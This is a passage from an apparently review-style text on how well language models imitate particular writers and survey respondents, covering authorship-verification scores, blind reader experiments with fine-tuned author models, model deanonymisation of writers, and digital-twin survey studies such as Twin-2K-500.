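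Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations, written from five samples, scored between 0.494 and 0.508, while text the model wrote with no information about the blogger scored 0.484. The samples therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between the model's default writing and the blogger's own.

Texts that the model wrote for different bloggers had a similarity of 0.858 to each other, which is higher than the similarity between real posts by the same blogger. LUAR could still usually distinguish a pair of generated texts aimed at one blogger from a pair aimed at two, with a score of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing. The prompt evidently changed something in the texts, though those aimed at each blogger were also about that blogger's subjects, which may have helped.

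The size of this gap is uncertain, because LUAR was not trained on machine-written text and a post written from a two-sentence summary differs from a spontaneous one in more than style. A second small model gave broadly the same result. Mikros reports a similar pattern for literary authors. GPT-4o's imitations of one author grouped together but remained separable from the author's real texts. GPT-4o also failed to pass as the target author in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026). All of these copies came from prompts, and fine-tuning on an author's books may give different results.

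### How topic inflates the scores

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues reported much better results for some kinds of writing. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A language model first summarised a real text by an everyday writer. The model under test then wrote its own version from the summary and five samples of that person's writing. Verification software accepted 95 to 97 per cent of the imitated news articles and about 96 per cent of the emails as the work of the same person. It accepted 50 to 66 per cent of the forum posts and only 17 to 21 per cent of the blog posts.

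The researchers also gave four of the models only the summary, with no samples or description of the author's style. The software still accepted 93 to 94 per cent of their news articles and 85 to 86 per cent of their emails. Because the test passes nearly every article by a model that isn't trying to imitate anyone, it isn't measuring imitation, and its results don't show that models can imitate formal writing but not informal writing.

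The attribution results have the same problem. Wang and colleagues counted a text as correctly attributed if the software ranked the real author among the five most likely candidates, out of 50 journalists, 150 email writers, 100 forum users or 100 bloggers.

| Kind of text | Summary only (%) | Summary and five samples (%) | Author's real texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 84–88 | 87–93 | 95 |
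| Emails | 27–29 | 56–62 | 80 |
| Forum posts | 19 | 26–36 | 90 |
| Blog posts | 16–20 | 38–44 | 96 |

Subject matter explains the high scores that models got without writing samples. Attribution software learns from an author's texts, and if a reporter always covers the same few companies, the company names identify the reporter as reliably as any habit of style. The summary given to the model contains those names, and the model repeats them in its article. The Austen copies described earlier had a milder form of this problem, since the classifier recognised some of them by the characters' names.

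The gain from adding the samples is more informative. It is only 2 to 7 percentage points for news, but about 30 for emails and more than 20 for blogs. So models seem to have picked up more of the individual's writing from emails and blogs than from news articles, where they got their best scores. Their blog imitations still fell far short of the bloggers' real posts. Gupta and Ishihara avoided much of this problem by asking for a review in a new product category, which is one reason to give their low figures more weight.

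Wang and colleagues found little benefit in going from two samples to ten. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text reduced correct attribution from 69 to 36 per cent for emails and from 44 to 22 per cent for blogs. The researchers suggest that samples from a narrow range of subjects show the model less of the author's stylistic variety. If they are right, this is a problem for retrieval, because it selects passages that are close in meaning. It may also help explain why retrieval alone captured so little of the user's style in the email assistant Panza.

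A text that passes as a particular person's can still be detected as machine-written. The verification software accepted 97 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's news articles, but GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classified only about 20 per cent of them as human. GPTZero may be better at detecting some companies' models than others, so its figures are a poor way to rank the models.

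### Two poets and two presidents

Famous people should be easy to imitate if the main obstacle were a lack of writing samples. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only the name and a topic. Classifiers then tried to separate the real texts from the imitations.

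Classifiers distinguished a person's real writing from generated imitations 84 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the person, the model and the type of classifier, using either the full text or eight stylistic measures. This task differs from verification. A program that can tell a real Whitman poem from a generated one may be detecting any sign of machine writing, so its success does not show that the imitation is unlike Whitman. The imitation could still be closer to Whitman's work than to any other poet's.

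The eight measures give some idea of what those traces were. The most useful overall was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

Alsadhan measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old and independent model. Obama's real tweets had a median perplexity of 64, which means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 64 equally likely words. The imitations had medians between 18 and 28, so their wording was much more predictable, as one would expect from sharpening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did match the median perplexity of both poets, but its poems varied less in perplexity than theirs did.

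Emotional tone also separated the real tweets from the imitations. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), Obama's tweets had a median of 20, while the three models' versions ranged from 78 to 97. Trump's median was also 20, but GPT-4o's imitation was far more cheerful, at 76, and Gemini's was angrier, at 3. Gemini's version looks like a caricature, and GPT-4o's seems to reflect an assistant's default cheerfulness. The models matched word and sentence length well enough that standard readability formulas, which depend on both, were of little use in telling real from imitation.

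The study's word counts also point to repetition. Obama's 3,000 real tweets used about 4,200 different words, while each model's 3,000 imitations used roughly 650 to 730. These figures come from multiplying the number of words by the share that were different. The prompts explain some of the difference, since they kept returning to economics and healthcare. Even so, 3,000 tweets with so small a vocabulary must repeat a great deal, which is hard to notice when reading one tweet.

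### Blind spots of the tests

Authorship software measures only the parts of style that its features capture. Marta's copy would score just as well if it reversed her opinion or invented a bus route.

Measures of style do not always agree. Sawant scored the same 1,000 texts with LUAR and with an older method that compares how often a writer uses 60 common function words. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The LUAR scores hardly differed between the ways of prompting, while the function-word scores were slightly better for the written style profile.

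Verification tests also miss repetition across texts, a more serious gap because readers often complain about it. They compare each new text with the person's samples, not with the copy's other texts. If a copy opened fifty reviews with the same joke, each review might pass. Detecting this would require counting phrases across all the copy's output.

Gupta and Ishihara point out that a successful imitation has to sound like both the person and the genre. Some of their models may have failed partly because they did not write like Amazon customers in general. People may also judge a copy differently than software does, so a review that LUAR places far from its supposed author could still fool someone who knows the author well.

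### Recognising an author and writing like one

Although models did poorly at imitation, recent ones identify authors well. Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who posts on LessWrong, gave Claude Opus 4.7 two short messages he had written to friends, translated from Finnish, and asked who had written them. The model named him about half the time. When given a proof of Pythagoras's theorem he had written in Finnish, it named him in five of six attempts. The texts were new and had never been on the public internet, so the model could not have memorised them.

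The content of the messages helps explain the first result. They mentioned Finns and described an experiment on whether language models can identify people, which leaves a short list of likely authors. Järviniemi also noticed that the model favours writers from his own circle. Given a single sentence about a conversation with the author's mother, it most often guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

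In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing a wider range of her own writing. Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column, from a school progress report, and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little. For one of them, it named two other members of the same private chat group, which suggests that it had picked up the group's shared way of writing. The reasons it gave were often nonsense, so they are poor evidence of which features it used.

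Not every version of Claude shows this ability reliably. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused requests to identify an author more often than Opus 4.7 did, and never succeeded on the kind of text that had worked with Opus 4.7. In the comments, one writer said it failed on one text and succeeded on another. Some commenters suspect that Anthropic trained the model not to answer. If so, it may still be able to recognize an author's style.

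A much larger study leaves little doubt that language models can identify who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public. With no list of candidates and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of November 2026, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also named the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

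Whether a model could identify a writer depended mostly on its exposure to that person's writing. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how familiar it was with various authors before testing it on their texts. It identified 92 per cent of stories by authors it had described as very familiar, and fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it had described as completely unfamiliar. Subject matter surely helps too, since a reviewer's expertise narrows the list of possible authors.

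Recognising an author is easier than writing as them. A few telling details can be enough to identify someone, but an imitation has to get hundreds of choices right in a row, and one phrase typical of the model can spoil it. There may also be a mathematical reason. To recognise an author, a model in effect compares p(text | author) for different authors. Suppose the model's own habits multiply the probability of a given text by about the same factor, whoever the author is supposed to be. That factor cancels out when the model compares Austen with Woolf as the author of a page, but when it writes a page as either of them, its habits still pull the wording the same way. This is only a sketch, but it fits Sawant's test, where the copies of bloggers differed from one another yet were all far from any human's writing.

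These results compare recognition and imitation only indirectly. The models that recognised authors so well are newer than the ones that failed at imitation, and their training data included those authors' writing, whereas the Amazon reviewers were obscure. A model that can identify Piper from 125 words might imitate her better than Gemini or Claude imitated a stranger from three product reviews. Testing one model on both tasks with the same writers would show how much of what it has learned about a person's style it can use when it writes.

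## Reader experiments: can people tell the copy from the original?

Authorship software rates most prompted copies as very unlike the writing of the person they imitate, but copies are usually written for people, who may be satisfied with a text that fails the software's test. Researchers have tested readers in two main ways. In a blind pairwise comparison, readers see two texts without knowing who or what wrote them, and choose the better one or the one closer to the author's style. In a pick-the-original test, they try to find the real person's text among imitations. Pairwise comparisons often don't include the real text, so a copy can win just by being better than another copy.

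### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a large pairwise experiment on imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human imitations came from 28 writers at leading American MFA programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

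For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage. They then wrote that passage in the author's voice, in up to 450 words. The summary for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for instance, described a dinner party where a character speaks bluntly about race after drinking some white wine. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of 2024, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine excerpt.

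The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. They excluded the passage that the model would later imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 more pairs.

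The 28 writers also served as judges, but never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers from an online panel. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair of excerpts. They saw only the two excerpts when judging quality. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

### How often readers chose the model

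Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Suppose that readers choose the model's excerpt in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds in favour of the model are 75 to 25, or 3, and the odds in favour of the human are 25 to 75, or 1/3. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1/3, which is 9. If p is the share of comparisons that the model wins, then in this experiment

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

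A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a higher ratio means the model won more often. Squaring makes the differences look larger than they are, since a ratio of 9 means the model won three times out of four. The percentages for prompting below are approximate conversions using this formula, averaged over three models.

| Judges and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: model chosen (%) | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: model chosen (%) |
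|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29 | 8.16 | 74 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27 | 1.87 | 58 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51 | 16.65 | 80 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57 | 5.42 | 70 |

The trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts when the models had only a prompt. After fine-tuning, they preferred the models' excerpts, strongly for style but modestly for quality (95 per cent confidence interval about 52 to 63 per cent). General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted models and the human writers, and liked the prompted models' prose better.

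A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon gives different percentages for the same experiment. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of cases when the model was prompted, but preferred the model's text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. These figures correspond to 124 of the 150 pairs and 56 of the 90, so the paper probably counts each pair once, by the majority vote of its three judges.

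The excerpts help explain the reversal. Gemini, prompted to write as Junot Díaz about a couple on a beach after an affair, produced "the sand stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you". Three trained writers all preferred the human version, and one complained that Gemini's version spelled out exactly what to conclude. The fine-tuned model used Spanish slang and joking parentheses, as Díaz does, and ended with the woman crying in the bathroom and added no comment. All three judges of this excerpt chose it over the same human version, although one found some of its similes overwrought.

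Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, or one in 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning won over the trained writers by removing typical machine habits such as clichés. Their analysis supports this only in part. Under prompting, the more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less these judges liked it, but cliché density accounted for 16 per cent of that effect. Adding two other features raised the share to 25 per cent, so most of what put the judges off remains unidentified.

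Fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, compared with about $25,000 for one of the human writers to produce a manuscript of that length. Someone would still have to shape the model's text into a book. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon suggests that the model struggled with Tony Tulathimutte's style partly because he has written only two books, and partly because his humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to copy. The second explanation fits the results better, since authors with more books were no easier to imitate than authors with few.

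### The competition was other imitators

The fine-tuned models beat human imitators, but the experiment did not test them against the authors themselves. Readers used the authors' real passages only as a reference for judging style. The experiment therefore cannot show that readers would prefer a model's text to new work by Atwood, or that they would mistake it for hers.

The human imitators were also at a disadvantage. They had 20 excerpts to learn from, while each fine-tuned model had trained on all the author's available books. The researchers discarded machine excerpts that omitted part of the summary or copied the author word for word. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, while one human excerpt went to the judges with the misspelling "fanatasizing". The corrections probably helped the models more on quality than on style.

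The results for individual authors rest on very little text. On style, the fine-tuned model did significantly better than the human writers for 26 of the 30 authors, but each of these results compares one excerpt from the model with three by human writers. Another excerpt from the same model might have done worse. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so the results mostly reflect their taste.

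Everyone also learned from the summaries what happens in the passage. A model that can write Adichie's dinner party in her voice may still be unable to predict which scene she would write next.

### Readers and software compared

The trained writers judged the prompted copies to be poor imitations, and the authorship software's results were largely the same. The general readers rated the prompted models' style as highly as the human writers', which seems to conflict with the software's results. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on style was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence that the models wrote like the authors.

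The results for the fine-tuned copies don't contradict the software's results either, because readers compared two imitations, while the software checks whether a text falls within a set distance of the author's writing. Suppose the model's excerpt is at a distance of 0.30 from the author's writing and the human imitation is at 0.35. A reader with perfect judgement would choose the model's excerpt every time, but both texts would fail a verification test with a threshold of 0.26. Pangram can't show how close either text is, because it detects signs of machine writing and has no information about how Atwood writes. Running authorship software on both the fine-tuned excerpts and the human imitations would show whether the models came close to the authors' writing or were only closer than the human imitators.

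### Finding the real person among the copies

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to the model and to Dennett himself, collected four machine answers to each without picking the best, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

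The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his real answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The researchers had expected 80 per cent. Readers of philosophy blogs reached 48 per cent, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The imitations often fooled the experts, but the experts still picked Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. Their wrong choices were spread over four machine answers, an average of about 12 per cent each, so they chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as a typical imitation. If the same preference held between just two answers, they would pick Dennett's about 80 per cent of the time.

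Some experts may have chosen the model's answers because they exaggerated Dennett's style. If the model used his favourite phrasings more often than he did, its answers could have sounded more like him than his own did. Counting those phrasings in both sets of answers would test this. The experiment also differed from a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine, because participants read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

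Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, did let the judges ask questions. They used a prompt and retrieval to build a copy of one member of their team from ten years of private messages. In each round, one of the person's friends or colleagues chatted with two hidden participants for up to ten minutes about an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, and then guessed which one was real.

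Judges picked the real person over the copy in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten more rounds, the copy took the real person's place against a friend impersonating that person, and the judges chose the copy seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With so few rounds, the real person would have needed 15 wins out of 20, or the copy 9 out of 10, to rule out luck at the usual standard. The 13 wins are consistent with a copy that fools friends half the time, but also with one that fools them only one time in five.

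The rules also made the copy harder to detect, because judges could not ask personal questions such as what they had given the person for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues wanted to prevent questions that would make the game trivial. This makes sense for a test of conversational manner, but a suspicious friend would ask such questions in real life.

### Politicians on *Question Time*

Most people know public figures only slightly, so for them a copy may only need to be plausible. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took 520 replies from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the audience question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked for a conversational reply of about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated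 replies, believing all came from the programme.

Participants rated the copies as more authentic than the real replies. When they saw one reply at a time, the gap was 0.66 standard deviations, a moderate difference (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). It shrank to 0.22 when they saw the real and generated replies side by side. The copies led by much more in coherence and relevance, by over one standard deviation in the single-reply test.

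The comparison favoured the model because the participants read transcripts of speakers answering live on television. The real speakers often used phrases such as "I think", which the model mostly left out. Its replies also repeated far more of the words in the question. In preliminary work, Herbold and colleagues tried a program that told real replies from generated ones with 89 per cent accuracy, using differences that evidently did not bother the participants.

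However, participants rated a real reply as less authentic when the researchers attached it to a randomly chosen speaker. They had some idea of what each speaker would say, and a Wikipedia paragraph, which typically gives a politician's party and offices, provided enough information to meet those expectations.

Participants judged about half the copies to differ in content from the real reply and only a third to be similar, but how authentic a copy seemed was almost unrelated to this similarity. A copy of a politician can therefore convince the public while taking a position the politician did not take. The experiment measures credibility, which matters a great deal for disinformation but is weak evidence of fidelity.

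### Why trained and general readers disagree

In the interview, Dhillon says that general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow, while the trained writers were put off by over-explained emotions and stock metaphors. An experiment on ordinary machine-written text, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, supports the point about general readers. Participants found the human text more readable in only about 30 per cent of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback on their answers partly corrected this mistake.

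Readers' judgments also depend on whether they know the person being copied. In the private-message study by Guo and colleagues, the volunteer's friends and a group of strangers ranked the volunteer's real replies among those of five copies. The friends put the real reply first most often. The strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred a copy that could look up old messages but had no fine-tuning. Copies of this kind did worst with the friends. One such copy's reply, about city life, was longer and more balanced than the volunteer's blunt answer, and could easily seem more thoughtful to someone who did not know how the volunteer talks.

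The trained writers' judgement has its own bias. They often justified their choices with the workshop rule "show, don't tell", and the human excerpts came from people with the same training. Their preference for human text over text from prompted models may therefore partly reflect a shared taste in prose. A shared taste cannot explain why they preferred the machine's writing after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that some of the writers, interviewed afterwards, had lost confidence in their own taste because of this change.

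### Repeating the experiment

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite two later pieces of journalism as support. In a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in March 2026, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine-written passages to human ones. *The New Yorker* reported that accomplished novelists struggled to distinguish fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The quiz supports the finding that many readers like machine prose, but it does not show that the prose is faithful to a particular author. Neither piece repeats the comparison between fine-tuned models and trained imitators. A proper replication would need new writers, new judges and several excerpts from each model.

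Repeating the prompting half with ChatGPT has become harder. According to The Next Web (2026), an audit published on 15 July 2026 found that the chatbot refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones, and by 27 July it was refusing for dead authors too. Hajdari (2026) also reports that the refusals cover both living and dead writers. They may not be uniform, since Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, had no trouble getting imitations of Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe but could not get one of Stephen King. ChatGPT offers the broad qualities of King's kind of story instead of his exact style. The same audit found that Gemini complied without restriction, Claude and Copilot complied with disclaimers or warnings, and Perplexity refused.

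Experimenters usually use a model through its programming interface, where the rules may differ from those in the chatbot. They could also supply excerpts without naming the author. But if the maker's policy still limits how closely a model imitates an author's style, a low score reflects that policy as well as the model's ability, and the two are hard to separate. This is less of a problem in tests with private people, because the rule concerns famous authors.

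### What one excerpt cannot show

All the literary excerpts were short. Dhillon expects the imitation of voice to carry over to longer work, because a writer's voice is noticeable within a short passage. He considers plot, pacing and consistency over a whole book a harder problem, which his group is still studying.

Like verification software, readers who see one text at a time miss repetition. Suppose an author uses an image once in 50 passages and the copy uses it once in three. A judge who reads one passage by the copy will probably not see the image, and if it does appear, it will seem well chosen. Someone who reads 30 passages will see it about ten times. The experiment used only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so no judge could have noticed such repetition.

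The fine-tuned imitation of Tulathimutte uses "to be honest" twice in its last sentence. One of the trained writers quoted that sentence in full and praised the ending as "stronger, more fluent" than the human version. In a single excerpt, the repetition reads as the character's nervous voice. A reader would need many more excerpts from the same model to tell whether all its characters talk that way.

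## Repeated surveys: does the copy give the person's answers?

Surveys test a copy's opinions more directly than the reader experiments did. Researchers ask the person and the copy the same questions and compare the answers. Some also ask the person again a few weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life, family, work and views on current issues, following a script sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then put each participant's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Each copy answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes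 and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. According to the paper, the copies reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

### What the 85 per cent measures

The copies chose the same option as the person on 68.85 per cent of the questions, where random guessing would have matched about 27 per cent. When the participants answered the questions again, they chose the same option as before on 81.25 per cent. Dividing the copies' score by the participants' own gives 0.85.

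The copy's score is divided by the participants' agreement with themselves because no copy can match every answer from a person who answers differently on different days. If Marta says in June that she trusts newspapers and in July that she doesn't, a single prediction can match only one of those answers. The test-retest ceiling is the highest score a prediction can reach, given how much people change their own answers. For exact matches, participants' self-agreement only approximates this ceiling. Someone who randomly answers "yes" nine times in ten agrees with their earlier answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that always predicts "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time.

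Much of the 85 per cent did not depend on the interview. Copies given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same scale, and copies given a paragraph the participant had written about themselves scored 70. The two-hour interview added about 14 points. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate copies of people, calls this difference the best existing estimate of how much detailed personal information helps. It also points out that the test covers recorded questionnaire answers, so it cannot show whether a copy would pass as the person in conversation, where agreeing too much with the user can also distort the copy's opinions.

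### The parts of an answer

Even a copy that receives only a few facts about a person can score well because people's answers have a lot in common. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what people share from what is particular to each of them. They treat an answer as a sum of four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + view on this item + noise

The item mean is all respondents' average answer to a question. A person's general tendency is how much higher or lower they answer than other people across all the questions. Their view on the item is any further difference that stays the same when they answer the question again, and noise is the part that changes.

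The table applies this to Marta, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).

| Proposal | Item mean | General tendency | View on this item | Noise | Marta's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | 55 | +5 | −40 | +3 | 23 |
| Free bus travel for pensioners | 70 | +5 | +10 | −4 | 81 |
| Longer library hours | 65 | +5 | +5 | +2 | 77 |
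| More benches on main roads | 60 | +5 | +25 | −1 | 89 |

Suppose a program has no information about Marta and predicts the average answer to each question. It misses her answers by 32, 11, 12 and 29 points, or 21 on average, which gives it an accuracy of 79 out of 100. Yet it predicts that she mildly favours closing the high street, which she strongly opposes, and that she is lukewarm about benches, which matter a great deal to her.

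The program's error on each question is the sum of the last three parts. When people's answers are fairly close to the average, predicting the average for everyone produces small errors and high accuracy. A correlation across one person's answers has the same weakness, because most people rate free bus travel higher than closing a street, and each question's average already reflects that order.

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the copy's prediction. If d is the person's deviation from the item mean and d̂ is the predicted deviation, the score is

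R² = (correlation between d and d̂)²

over all people and questions. It gives the share of the variation in people's deviations that a straight-line rule could predict from the copies' answers. Predicting the item mean for everybody earns nothing, because every predicted deviation is then zero.

Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the models' predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer to each question.

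### How much of the person the copies recover

Estimating the four parts requires data from people who have answered the same questions twice, which the public dataset Twin-2K-500 provides. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, then answered some of them again, typically about four weeks later. The dataset also includes answers from copies, which researchers in this field call digital twins. Its creators made each copy by giving GPT-4.1-mini the person's earlier answers, except the ones it had to predict.

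In Twin-2K-500, 61.2 per cent of the variation in people's deviations from the average answer to each question is stable across repeated surveys. Of this, 54.8 percentage points come from views on particular questions and only 6.4 from general tendencies. The remaining 38.8 per cent is noise, which a copy can't predict, so the test-retest ceiling for R² is 61.2 per cent.

The copies' R² was 5.28 per cent, about an eleventh of what was possible. They recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the item-specific views. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of those views, short of 100 because earlier answers also contain noise. Human inconsistency therefore explains little of the copies' failure, since most of what they missed persisted in people's answers a month later.

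Ahn and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more datasets. The first is the Megastudy, a set of 19 new studies for which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited back the Twin-2K-500 participants. These studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The second, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The third, ANES, is an American election survey, for which the predictions came from GPT-3. The accuracy measures differ between rows, so the two accuracy figures in a row can be compared only with each other.

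| Data | Accuracy of the copies | Accuracy of the item mean | R² of the copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28 |
| Megastudy | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44 |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77 |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83 |

The item mean was more accurate than the copies every time. It has an advantage because it comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the copies never saw. If nobody has answered a question yet, there is no item mean, and the copies' guess may be the best available. But that guess would mostly reflect how people in general would answer, rather than how the particular person would.

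A ratio like Park and colleagues' can also be high without any information about the individual. Twin-2K-500 reported that its copies reached 88 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the copies reached 89.0 per cent and the item mean reached 92.6 per cent. Their four datasets did not include Park and colleagues' data, so it is still unknown how much of the 85 per cent an average answer would have reached.

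The copies did pick up some real information about each person, but very little. The Megastudy predictions had an R² of 4.44 per cent. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other participants 10,000 times, R² never exceeded 0.036 per cent.

### Accuracy and telling people apart

Peng and colleagues had already found that detailed records hardly improved accuracy in the Megastudy. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies with a person's full record scored 0.748, copies with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629.

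The full records helped more with telling people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues computed the correlation between the copies' answers and the people's. It averaged 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no information about the person. The last figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

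The paper gives an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies given only the demographics answer 3 for both people, while copies given the full records answer 3 and 5. Every copy is wrong by one point, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control. That is useful for sorting people into groups, but much less useful for finding out what one person would say.

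A weak result could mean that the records lack the relevant information or that the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues tested how much the records can yield by fitting a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a person's other answers and penalises large weights. Its R² was 9.00 per cent in the Megastudy and 15.35 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the copies' scores. The records therefore contain usable information that the copies did not turn into correct predictions. But the regression learned its weights from other participants' answers to the target question, so it had information that the language model lacked. Even 15 per cent is far below the ceiling of 61 per cent, which suggests that the records contain little that helps predict the answers to many of the questions.

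Changing the model did not help much. Ahn and colleagues' score of 4.44 per cent came from GPT-4.1 and was the highest of the 23 released combinations of model, prompt and settings for the Megastudy. The other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent.

### Why more varied answers were not more accurate

The Megastudy copies also differed from one another less than the participants did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues interpret the model's default answers as starting estimates that a person's record moves only part of the way toward that person's answers.

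Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers, training one model on many people, unlike the models trained on a single author's books. Ahn and colleagues calculated that this raised the typical spread of answers to a question from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the share of variation that the copies recovered through item-specific views fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

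The two results are compatible because spread says nothing about who gives which answer. If someone handed Marta's answers to her neighbour and the neighbour's to Marta, the spread would be unchanged and both copies would be wrong. In terms of the formula,

R² = covariance(d, d̂)² / (variance of d × variance of d̂)

so extra variation in the predictions lowers R² unless it follows real differences between people. Raising the spread from 63 to 93 per cent multiplies the variance by about 2.2, since (0.93/0.63)² ≈ 2.2. If the added variation had nothing to do with the participants, the 4.31 points would fall to about 2.0, which is close to the observed 1.71. The calculation is rough, because the spread is a median over questions, but it suggests that fine-tuning made the copies differ from one another largely in the wrong ways.

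The copies' average answers also got worse, with their typical gap from the human average rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, a separate fine-tuned model lost even more of the item-specific views, which fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

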